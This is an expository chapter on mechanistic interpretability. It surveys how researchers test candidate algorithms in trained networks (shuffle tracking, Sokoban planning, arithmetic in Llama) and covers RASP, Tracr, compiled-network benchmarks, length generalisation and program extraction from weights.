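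In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), researchers altered some of the examples given to a network to make it produce a wrong answer of their choice. They proved that altering one example is enough if the network takes a single gradient step. The same alterations made GPT-2-style transformers less accurate but didn't move their predictions to the chosen answer, so these transformers probably don't take a single gradient step. Attacks designed for one large transformer also often failed on another that differed only in its random seed. The two may have learned different algorithms, or they may have learned approximations of the same algorithm that fail on different inputs, since these attacks exploit the inputs on which an approximation is least accurate.

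### Keeping track of shuffles

The networks that Stander and colleagues studied combined two shuffles. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to combine up to 100 shuffles and give the order of the objects after each one. Computer scientists have proved that many other problems about a changing situation, such as following the state of a simple machine, can be rewritten as shuffles of five objects.

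The researchers started with three candidates from earlier theoretical work and added one of their own:

- *Step by step*: apply one shuffle per layer, from left to right.
- *Parallel*: find the order at every position within a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. There is a known way to do this for three objects but not for five.
- *Associative scan*: combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, pairs into fours, fours into eights, and so on. This works because (ab)(cd) gives the same result as applying a, b, c and d in turn.
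- *Parity scan*: first work out at every position whether the total number of two-object swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. Then find the rest with a scan.

These candidates predict how many positions have the correct order after each layer. For a sequence of 16 shuffles:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Associative scan | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

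The parallel algorithm predicts a jump to all 16 at some fixed layer. The parity scan predicts the same doubling as the associative scan, but also that a probe should be able to read parity at every position from an early layer.

Li and colleagues tested these predictions with probes and by swapping activations. They changed the first shuffle, which changes the final order, and then restored the original activations at one layer for the beginning of the sequence. If the network runs a scan, the number of positions they must restore to recover the original answer should grow exponentially with the layer's depth.

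Nearly all the networks behaved like one of the two scans, and the probes and swaps always identified the same one. The researchers found no sign of the other two algorithms, even for three objects, where the parallel one is possible. The step-by-step algorithm was unlikely from the start for long sequences, since 100 shuffles would take about 100 layers, far more than these networks have, while a scan needs only seven.

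The order of the training data was sometimes enough to decide which scan a network learned. The researchers could also influence the choice by training networks on another task first. Those trained to tell even from odd went on to learn the parity scan, while those trained to predict text made up of shuffle symbols grouped into topics always learned the associative scan, which tended to remain accurate on longer sequences.

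Li and colleagues describe their predictions as necessary but not sufficient, because another algorithm might produce the same patterns. Their description of the parity scan also doesn't specify how the network combines the remaining information after computing parity. They suspect this step relies on memorised cases.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game *Sokoban*, the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in search procedure or model of the rules. Its three layers store information in grids that match the board, and the network runs them three times before each move.

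The main candidate is *bidirectional search*. To find a route for a box:

1. Start one path at the box and another at the target.
2. Extend both by a square.
3. Abandon any path that is blocked.
4. Repeat until two paths meet.

One alternative is forward search, which starts only from the boxes and so should never produce a piece of path attached only to a target. Another is a collection of learned reactions to the current board, with no plan, in which case nothing inside the network should act as a route that a researcher could edit.

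Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read from each square's activations whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The predicted pushes formed connected routes that grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. The plans also improved when the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting.

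One experiment tested whether the plans affect the network's behaviour, using 200 levels with a short and a long route. Edits to the activations marked the short route as unused and pointed the player towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the network then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with about 30% after random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's route instead of the player's succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases.

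These edits are good evidence against a collection of reactions. The evidence for a search in both directions was weaker, because it consisted of examples the researchers inspected by eye. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that the plan predicts moves about 50 steps ahead. The researchers in that study also saw the network walk in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

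Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then found the search in the weights (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). The network's layers contain 96 *channels*, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means that the player or a box will leave that square in a particular direction, or in one of several. Removing the information these channels carried over from earlier moves lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

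The weights between the channels build the plan as follows:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board start short paths beside the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Other weights copy each path one square further, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker ones allow a turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along the path until it disappears.
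4. If two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

This account led to successful predictions. When the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a level of 40 × 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks. The explanation is still partial, since 21 channels have no clear meaning.

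### Adding numbers, months and weekdays

Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that language models add numbers as the Clock does, by adding angles on several circles. This suggests an obvious candidate for questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, so it could start at August and move six places around to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* compares this with a less direct method, in which the model could treat August as month 8, calculate 8 + 6 = 14, and then convert 14 to February.

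The two candidates give the same answer but different intermediate results. If the model adds modulo 12, it should represent the sums 3 and 15 the same way, because both lead to March, whereas if it does ordinary addition first, the representations should differ. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the subspace that holds the result, then copied its contents from questions about months into prompts of the form "a + b =".

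Copying from "Six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, and sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers. The intervention produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, if one includes those where the model answered 114 instead of 14. It never produced a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, gave February. The circle of weekdays also appeared too late to be where the calculation happens, because probes found it at the last word only from about layer 22, and the result was already present after layer 18.

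When Llama failed on a question such as "What month is twenty months after October?", it had often calculated the correct sum, 30. Copying the sum into an addition prompt produced the right number in 63% of these cases. Llama evidently had trouble converting large sums into months, a step that *Arithmetic in the Wild* does not explain.

The addition itself depends largely on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Removing them reduced Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the layer's other MLP neurons left accuracy at 86%. The neurons form groups that follow circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. For 18 + 4, the group for 2 indicates an even number, the group for 10 indicates a number ending in 2, and the groups for the larger circles narrow the answer to 22.

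### Many partial rules instead of one algorithm

In all four cases, a rival explanation is that the network runs no single algorithm. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large number of partial rules that each favour certain answers. For 26 + 47, one rule might favour answers between 65 and 80, and another those that end in 3. Each rule allows many wrong answers, but only 73 satisfies both.

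If this is right, a causal model with a few variables is the wrong kind of explanation. Such a model could still have a fairly high interchange intervention accuracy, because some of the rules would respond to the same quantities as the model's variables. The network would probably fail on scattered groups of inputs where too few rules apply, and do badly on inputs unlike those in training.

Some of the evidence fits this description. Llama has two neurons that deal with even and odd results, one of which responds only when both numbers are even. Each neuron alone looks like a partial rule, and removing both made neighbouring wrong answers more likely. The networks that learned the parity scan use a shortcut. All the shuffle networks become much less accurate beyond a certain sequence length, usually close to the longest in training.

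*Arithmetic in the Wild* offers a partial answer for addition. Each neuron for a given circle does part of the computation, and their outputs add up to an arrow that points at the correct remainder. One formula describes what the whole group does, and the same neurons handle numbers, hours, weekdays and months. A collection of unrelated rules would give no reason to expect this. But the 28 neurons don't account for everything. When only these neurons remained in the layer, most of the new errors involved two large numbers. The researchers think they missed some neurons for the larger circles, though separate rules for large numbers could also explain the errors.

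For shuffles, Li and colleagues conclude that a network can combine a heuristic with a structured algorithm. The parity scan is an example, and one can test its two parts separately. In Sokoban, rules learned for particular boards can't easily explain the 40 × 40 level, but a procedure that extends paths square by square should work on a board of any size.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* extends the idea of many rules to language models as a whole. It argues that their outputs come from parallel mechanisms that differ in reliability and can reinforce, replace or outweigh one another. If so, a model can contain a sound algorithm and still give a wrong answer, as Llama's correct sum of 30 illustrates. A swap can also fail even when the algorithm is present, because another mechanism might compensate for the change. Researchers therefore need evidence from several kinds of test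 before they reject a candidate.

### What a familiar name can hide

The name "gradient descent" covers several different findings. It is almost literally correct for a single simplified attention layer, but for deeper networks it refers to GD++, which has two tuned numbers per layer. The contrast with Newton's method is also less sharp than it sounds, because Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method by approximating the inverse indirectly. Researchers could disagree about whether to call this variant gradient descent or a second-order method while agreeing about every calculation in the network.

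Recent papers still use the names differently. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) summarizes most earlier findings as "basically the gradient descent algorithm", while *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) distinguishes gradient descent for simplified transformers from Newton-type methods. The distinction matters in practice because plain gradient descent slows down badly on uneven data, and the transformers that Fu and colleagues tested did not.

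In Llama's "base-10 addition", neurons add angles on circles that suit decimal numbers. This doesn't require carrying, although the name can suggest the school method of adding digits column by column and carrying a one. The finding therefore supports Kantamneni and Tegmark's idea of trigonometric addition, and rules out only the more specific idea that Llama uses a circle of 12 for months.

A name can also imply that a network has a goal. AI safety researchers use *mesa-optimiser* for a network that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. Von Oswald and colleagues apply the term to transformers that do regression. Taufeeque and colleagues object that fitting coefficients isn't the behaviour of an agent, and present their Sokoban network as a real example of a mesa-optimiser.

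But their network also differs from what "search" and "goal" might suggest. The values in its path channels don't reflect a route's length, although one would expect them to, since each move in training carried a small penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and a built-in preference for some directions over others settles ties. Knowing this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the network choose the longer of two routes, which someone who knew only that it "searches" would have had no reason to expect.

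## Programming languages that match the transformer, and compiled networks

Most textbook algorithms are designed for a machine that takes one step at a time, can repeat a step as often as the input requires, and can look up any item in memory at any time. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, works on all tokens at once, and moves information between positions only through attention. Someone who writes a candidate in an ordinary language such as Python can therefore easily describe a procedure that the network couldn't carry out. The step-by-step method for tracking long sequences of shuffles was one such candidate.

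*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language designed to avoid this problem. Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, so a transformer could in principle compute any program written in it.

### The operations of RASP

Every variable in a RASP program is a list with one value for each position in the input. Two lists exist from the start: the tokens and their position numbers. The programmer makes new lists with three main operations:

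- An *element-wise* operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. Adding 2 to the list 1, 2, 3 gives 3, 4, 5. This corresponds to an MLP layer.
- *Select* compares every position with every other and records which pairs meet a condition, such as holding the same token. The result is a square grid of yes and no, which corresponds to an attention pattern.
- *Aggregate* takes such a grid and a list, and averages the list's values over the positions that each position has selected. If those values are 10 and 20, the result is 15. If there is only one, aggregate copies it. A select and an aggregate together correspond to an attention head.

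RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer can't add layers when it receives a longer text.

These restrictions can lead to better first guesses. Because the aggregate operation computes averages, Weiss and colleagues check whether parentheses balance by comparing the shares of opening and closing parentheses so far. A year later, the Redwood team found that their trained network used proportions in a very similar way.

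Four lines of RASP are enough for induction, which means retrieving the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. In plain notation, and assuming that each position can see only itself and earlier positions, as in a language model:

```
behind   = select(other position = own position - 1)
previous = aggregate(behind, tokens)
match    = select(other previous = own token)
next     = aggregate(match, tokens)
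```

The first two lines give each position a copy of the token before it. The third selects the positions whose previous token is the same as the current token, and the fourth fetches the token found there. On the input A B C A B:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | A | B | C | A | B |
| previous | – | A | B | C | A |
| positions selected by match | none | none | none | 2 | 3 |
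| next | – | – | – | B | C |

At position 4, the current token is A. The token before position 2 is also A, so the program fetches the B from position 2. It needs two attention heads in successive layers because match depends on the first head's result.

### From a program to weights

Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but they didn't produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, took this step at Google DeepMind. Tracr is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a machine can run, and here the result is a working transformer. It has six steps:

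1. Trace the program and draw a graph of which variables depend on which.
2. List the values that each variable could take. The list is finite because the programmer fixes the alphabet and the maximum input length.
3. Translate each operation separately into an attention head or a small MLP.
4. Place these blocks in layers so that each comes after everything it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own subspace of the activations, at right angles to all the others and reserved for it in every layer.
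6. Merge the blocks within each layer and write out the weight matrices.

In the induction program with an alphabet of A, B and C, the variable "previous" would have three numbers to itself, and the value A would be (1, 0, 0). The selector "match" becomes a matrix that scores pairs of positions. If t_i is the vector for the token at position i, and p_j the vector for "previous" at position j, the score is

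$$100\,(t_i \cdot p_j)$$

This score is 100 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. Every input starts with a special marker, which gets a score of 50. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, so a matching position gets about 5 × 10²¹ times as much weight as the marker. If nothing matches, the marker outweighs each other position by the same factor, which gives the head a harmless place to attend. A second matrix then copies the token from the selected position into the subspace for "next".

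An element-wise operation on letters becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table, with the output for each possible input stored in its weights. For numbers, the MLP divides the range of inputs into small intervals and assigns an output to each. The induction program has no element-wise operations, so its MLP layers would do nothing.

RASP can also count selected positions, although attention only computes averages. Tracr makes a head attend equally to the marker and the w selected positions. The marker's share of the attention is then 1/(1 + w), and the MLP layer calculates w from that share.

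### Networks with a known answer

Because researchers know what every part of a compiled transformer does, they can use it to check whether an interpretability method finds the right circuit, which nobody knows for certain in an ordinary trained network.

However, RASP programs are hard to write, which kept many researchers from using Tracr. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers. They asked GPT-4 to write all the programs, but only 49 were correct, so they wrote the rest by hand. A program counted as correct if it ran without errors, gave the right output on 1,000 test inputs, passed Tracr's own checks, and compiled to a transformer that also gave the right outputs. In a separate test on 101 of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 57 (56%) with up to five attempts each, compared with 96% when it could use Python. Much stronger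 models have come out since, so these figures are a poor guide to how well language models write RASP now.

Compiled networks are also unusually clean, since most of their weights are zero and their variables never overlap the way they often do in trained networks. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore recommend compiled transformers for testing methods but not for developing them. A method that works on trained networks should also work on compiled ones, but the reverse doesn't follow. Lindner and colleagues call testing on compiled networks "a minimum bar".

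Training a matrix to squeeze a compiled network's activations into fewer dimensions can be used to try to make the network more realistic. One network, which computes the share of tokens so far that are "x", worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate when compressed, but its activations no longer matched the original ones. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, while the compiled version has a separate dimension for each possible position. The original weights therefore no longer reliably showed how the compressed network worked.

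In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new transformers to follow known programs. Of their 86 networks, 85 are based on RASP programs, 26 of them written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from TracrBench. The remaining network is based on a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small. That circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name.

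For each program, Gupta and colleagues matched the heads and MLP layers of the compiled network to parts of a new network, which also had spare heads. They then trained the new network towards three goals:

- On ordinary inputs, it gives the right answer.
- After a swap in a matched part, it gives the same output as the compiled network after the corresponding swap.
- After a swap in any other part, its answer stays the same.

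Earlier researchers had trained networks on the first two goals. Without the third, one part outside the intended circuit could add a quantity and another could subtract it. This would not affect the output until someone swapped only one of them. When Gupta and colleagues left out the third goal, parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output. With all three, the 16 networks in their main evaluation passed every swap on held-out inputs. In the example they plotted, the weights had nearly the same distribution as those of a normally trained network.

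Gupta and colleagues used these networks to compare five tools that search for circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly did better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can leave out. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, had been inconclusive. But ACDC's lead could partly be a side effect of how the networks were made. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded. Another gradient-based tool did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients can't be a problem for all such tools.

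The circuits themselves may not be completely right either. Replacing activations outside them with their averages had no effect, but replacing those activations with zeros did, although many researchers consider replacement with zeros an unreliable test. The networks are also very small, and each performs a single task.

Sun and Toneva used the same technique to make 100 variants of each of their six programs for checking lists of the numbers 1 to 10. They wanted to test a method for telling from activations whether two networks run the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43 to each other and 0.01 to the two counting programs. Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew to check these results.

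### Layers and heads

Compiling a program also shows whether a candidate fits into a given network. Each aggregate takes one head, and the head has to come after everything it depends on, so the program sets an upper limit on the number of layers and heads that the task requires. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of exactly the size their programs needed, then repeated the training with one layer fewer. They also looked at whether the attention patterns resembled those of the program:

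| Task | Layers in program | Accuracy at this size | With one layer fewer | Attention fits program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 2 | 99.9% | 23.1% | partly |
| For each token, count how many different tokens are equally frequent | 2 | 99.0% | 40.5% | no |
| Sort | 2 | 99.8% | 99.0% | no |
| List tokens by frequency | 3 | 93.9% | 84.0% | no |
| Check parentheses | 2 | 99.3% | 96.9% | no |

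For reversing and counting, the program's size was a good estimate of the network size needed. The sorting networks barely got worse without the second layer, apparently because they had learned a different program. Their alphabet was small enough for one head to count how often each token occurs, and each position can compute from these counts which token belongs there. A two-layer RASP program can show that two layers are enough for a task, but it doesn't rule out a one-layer solution.

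The table also shows that a program can solve a task without describing how a trained network solves it. For three of the tasks (counting, sorting and listing by frequency), Weiss and colleagues trained more transformers with a penalty for attention patterns that differed from the program's. These networks reached at least 99% accuracy with similar patterns, so transformers can learn to run these programs. Without the penalty, they mostly solved the same tasks with other patterns.

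The same caution applies to other languages of this kind. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) present a language whose programs consist of condition-action rules and which compiles into a slightly modified transformer. One of their programs learns a template from a single example. Given that "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", it can convert "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" in the same way. Smolensky and colleagues say they explain how a network could do this but can't yet answer how trained language models do it. They offer their programs as a source of hypotheses precise enough to test.

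### Short programs and longer inputs

A procedure that takes three lines in Python may take thirty in RASP or be impossible to write, so the length of a RASP program also indicates how simple a candidate is for a transformer. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits their training data. They measured length in RASP-L, a version of RASP that bans most arithmetic on position numbers because weights that do this arithmetic correctly for 20 tokens may fail for 50.

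From this idea they derived the *RASP length-generalisation conjecture*. A transformer will probably handle inputs longer than any in its training if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer could solve the task at every length.
- There is a short RASP-L program for the task.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on other inputs.

Zhou and colleagues found short programs for counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent token, sorting, and copying a string without repeated tokens. Transformers generalised well on all four. For example, those trained to count on sequences of up to 60 tokens were almost perfect at 150. The researchers found no simple programs for addition, for copying strings made of only two letters, or for *parity* (deciding whether the number of 1s is even or odd). On addition and parity, accuracy was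 no better than chance once inputs were five tokens longer than in training.

The induction program explains why the two copying tasks differ. If no token repeats, a network can copy a string by finding the current token in the original and writing the one that follows it. In "abaab", the letter a is sometimes followed by b and sometimes by a, so the network has to keep track of its position. That requires the kind of arithmetic that RASP-L bans.

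Zhou and colleagues got better evidence by changing the tasks. Labelling the digits of two numbers and writing their sum in reverse makes the program much shorter. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through all the digits. When the sum was written in the normal order, labels alone didn't help with such long carries, but training on carries of many lengths did, as the third condition predicts. Parity also became learnable when the network could write down the running result after each 1.

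In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, to exchange the two letters, and to reverse the string. All three tasks have very short RASP programs, but the networks failed as soon as a string was longer than those in training. The conjecture's conditions probably didn't hold, so this isn't clear evidence against it. The training strings covered a narrow range of lengths, such as 31 to 40. The networks also wrote their answers one letter at a time, so they had to keep track of their position, whereas the short programs fill in all positions at once. When copying or exchanging letters, the networks mostly wrote the right letters and then stopped too early.

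A more serious weakness of the conjecture was that "no short program" could simply mean that nobody had found one. Yang and Chiang introduced a more precise dialect in 2024, called C-RASP, in which one can prove that a program doesn't exist. Its main operation counts the positions so far that meet some condition, and programs can add, subtract and compare these counts. Parentheses are easy to check this way:

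```
open     = number of "(" so far
close    = number of ")" so far
failures = number of positions so far where close > open
balanced = (open = close) and (failures = 0)
```

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, extended C-RASP with limited information about positions, such as which token comes directly before. They then proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner that sees all inputs up to half its maximum length and picks roughly the simplest transformer that gets them right. If the task has a C-RASP program, the learner has only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Longer training inputs eliminate the wrong ones, until the learner's choice is right for all inputs up to the maximum length.

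Ordinary training doesn't search for the simplest transformer, so Huang and colleagues also ran experiments. They took 17 sets of strings from an earlier benchmark, found C-RASP programs for 13, and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols succeeded on strings of 101 to 150 symbols for the 13 sets with programs, but failed for the other four.

They also proved that parity, addition and the copying of arbitrary strings have no C-RASP program. Copying fails because a program can carry only a fixed number of counts from the first half of the input to the second. If the first half has 1,000 letters, each count takes about 10 bits, but storing an arbitrary string of a's and b's takes 1,000 bits. Tracking shuffles must also have no C-RASP program, because the final order shows whether the number of two-object swaps was even or odd, which is the parity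 problem. This fits the finding that networks trained on shuffles become much less accurate on longer sequences. A transformer can still represent such tasks, as *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out, but it would need to be larger or have larger weights for longer inputs.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP "the standard formalism" for studying the abilities of the kind of transformers used in language models. But the theory guarantees success only if the training inputs are long enough, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proved that no general method can calculate how long they must be.

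This gap allows a case where the conjecture makes a wrong prediction, which *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain. Suppose the task is to accept strings with an even number of a's, but no more than 100. A C-RASP program can list the permitted numbers (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100), so the conjecture predicts that transformers will succeed, but they fail.

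Zetzsche and colleagues' answer is that program size matters. The list for the parity task grows in proportion to the limit, whereas a program that checks for more than 100 a's only has to store the number 100, which takes a few digits. They proved that a number of training examples exponential in the program's size is enough for two restricted forms of C-RASP. With a limit of 2k, this number is exponential in k for parity, but only polynomial in k for checking whether there are more than k a's. In experiments, transformers generalised poorly on parity and almost perfectly on the counting task. The proof gives a sufficient number of examples, not the minimum a network needs, so it makes the failure on parity less surprising but doesn't fully explain it.

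These results favour candidate programs that are short in C-RASP, especially if the network handles long inputs well. They don't identify the program that the network runs. For example, the program for induction takes only four lines, but Redwood Research had to refine essentially this account before it fitted a trained network well. Zhou and colleagues present their conjecture as a prediction about behaviour and don't claim that trained weights resemble compiled ones, which is one reason why others try to recover RASP programs directly from trained weights.

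## Extracting a program from trained weights

In extraction, the researcher starts with a trained network instead of an algorithm, and software turns the network's weights into a program that a person can read. The researcher no longer has to think of the algorithm, but still has to decide what kind of program the software may produce.

Researchers extracted programs from recurrent networks long before transformers existed. A recurrent network has a single memory vector, so it resembles a *finite-state machine*, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them depending on the next symbol. For example, a machine with two states can track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. If a network's memory vectors fall into a few tight clusters, a researcher can treat each cluster as a state and record which symbols lead from one to another. *Understanding AI from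 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares today's research on circuits with early work of this kind by Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996).

A list of states and transitions isn't always readable, though. If a network keeps a running total, the list would need a separate state for every total, and it would be hard to see that the network is just adding.

### From memory vectors to Python

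Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the step from states to formulas. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), works as follows:

1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found that does the task with 100% accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its outputs.
3. Work out which bits or whole numbers the memory vectors stand for.
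4. Write down two lookup tables, one for how the memory changes with each input and one for the output.
5. Find a short formula that reproduces each table.
6. Insert the formulas into a Python template that loops over the input.

Step 2 is necessary because many different sets of weights compute the same thing, and training produces one of them more or less at random. For example, rotating or stretching the memory vector doesn't change the output if the weights that read the vector undo the change. MIPS looks for a version in which the parts of the memory interact as little as possible, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds up the last five inputs, Michaud and colleagues show that the program extracted without simplification contains lines such as a = −b + c + 190 and outputs −d + 483, while the simplified program stores the last five numbers and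 adds them.

For step 3, suppose a memory value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are probably the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added. If the memory vectors instead form four clusters that stand for two bits, MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning pairs of bits to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

A network that adds binary numbers had four such clusters. The two bits turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry, and the core of the program is two lines long:

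```
output    = carry XOR digit1 XOR digit2
new carry = (carry + digit1 + digit2) > 1
```

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), the program starts with the digits on the right:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New carry | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs, written from right to left, are 100, which is binary for 4. Engineers call this procedure a ripple-carry adder. Because the procedure was now ordinary code, Michaud and colleagues could use a verification tool to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing could not have proved for the network.

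MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, a set that excluded those the networks couldn't learn perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when given two example lists and three attempts per task. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. Chance probably affected GPT-4 Turbo's score, since it found the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not of the last two or three. Language models have also improved so much since then that the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

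The failures are more useful. In some cases, the lookup table had a few wrong entries, so no simple formula fitted it, although a person could still guess the right one. In others, the network used a continuously varying quantity instead of whole numbers, and MIPS can't turn such a quantity into a table. Networks that had to find the most frequent number in a list kept track of it this way.

MIPS also trains its own networks and makes them as small as possible. For sixteen of the tasks, the network's memory needed to hold only one number. MIPS is therefore better at writing programs from examples than at explaining a network that someone else trained for another purpose.

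### Rewriting a transformer exactly

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts RASP programs from ordinary trained transformers of the GPT-2 type. The method first rewrites the whole network as a huge program with the same outputs, then removes as much of it as possible.

D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, is closer to the transformer than the original language is. Its select operation produces a grid of scores rather than yes-or-no values, and softmax turns those scores into attention weights. Every program starts with two variables, t and p. At position i, t_i is a list with a 1 for the token at that position and a 0 for every other token in the alphabet, and p_i encodes the position number in the same way.

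The rewriting relies on the fact that a GPT-2-style transformer starts by adding two vectors at each position, one for the token and one for the position. In symbols, the sum is Et_i + Pp_i, where E and P are tables of weights. An attention head with weight matrices Q and K then computes a score for positions i and j:

$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^T Q^T K (Et_j + Pp_j)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The first is

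$$t_i^T \,(E^T Q^T K E)\, t_j$$

The matrix in the middle has one row and one column for each token in the alphabet, so a researcher can look up, for example, how strongly "b" attends to "a". The entries of Q and K have no such labels.

An attention head averages the tokens and the positions using its attention weights, which gives two new variables. Heads in later layers can average these again, so the program has a variable for every path through the attention heads, such as "token, averaged by the first head, then by the third". Each MLP layer becomes an element-wise operation that starts new paths.

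The transformer's *layer normalisation* doesn't fit this scheme. It rescales each vector according to how widely its entries are spread. Because the amount of rescaling depends on the whole vector, the terms of a sum can't be treated separately. Huang and colleagues replace this amount with a constant. They prove that the rewriting is exact if the replacement leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but in practice they accept small changes. Baroni and colleagues had earlier found that trained language models could adapt to a similar replacement with little loss of performance.

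The result is an accurate program that is too long for anyone to read. A network with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four such layers becomes 16,201,616. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Its four heads add four averaged versions of every existing variable, and its MLP layer, split into a separate operation for each input, then doubles the total. The fourth layer therefore starts with 2,000 variables, and each of its four heads needs a line for every pair of them, which comes to 16 million lines in total.

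### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by giving each connection in the network a gate. A closed gate replaces the information passing through the connection with a constant that is the same for every input. Training adjusts the gates and the constants to keep the outputs close to those of the original network with as few open gates as possible. To avoid writing out 16 million lines, the software first prunes whole connections between heads and MLP layers, then individual paths, and finally the pairs of variables that a head compares.

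The result depends on how heavily the training penalises open gates, so the researchers try many settings. They measure each program's *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which its predictions match the network's at every position that counts. They count a decompilation as successful if some program reaches 90%, and they keep the shortest one that does.

The surviving lines still contain matrices of learned numbers. The software tries to replace these with *primitives* from a library the researchers wrote in advance. One primitive selects positions with the same token, another the position just before the current one, and another every third position. For MLP layers, the primitives include leaving the input unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. If no primitive preserves the match accuracy well enough, the software simplifies a matrix by pushing its entries towards zero and then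 towards whole numbers. For an MLP layer without a matching primitive, it displays example inputs and their effects for a person to interpret.

### Reading the results

For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, what remained was three lines, which in plain notation are:

```
shares     = aggregate(all positions so far, tokens)
scores     = shares of the letters, ignoring special markers
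prediction = letter with the highest score
```

Suppose the input is "banana" with a marker at each end. At the second marker, the head gives equal weight to all eight positions. The letter "a" gets 3/8 of the weight, "n" gets 2/8, and "b" gets 1/8, so the network answers "a". Huang and colleagues got the same three lines from the one-layer network and from the four-layer one whose full program had more than 16 million lines.

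For copying a string without repeated tokens, the software produced the induction program that appeared earlier in RASP form, this time from the weights and without the researchers' help. The program had separate rules for the special markers that make the network start with the first token and stop after the last.

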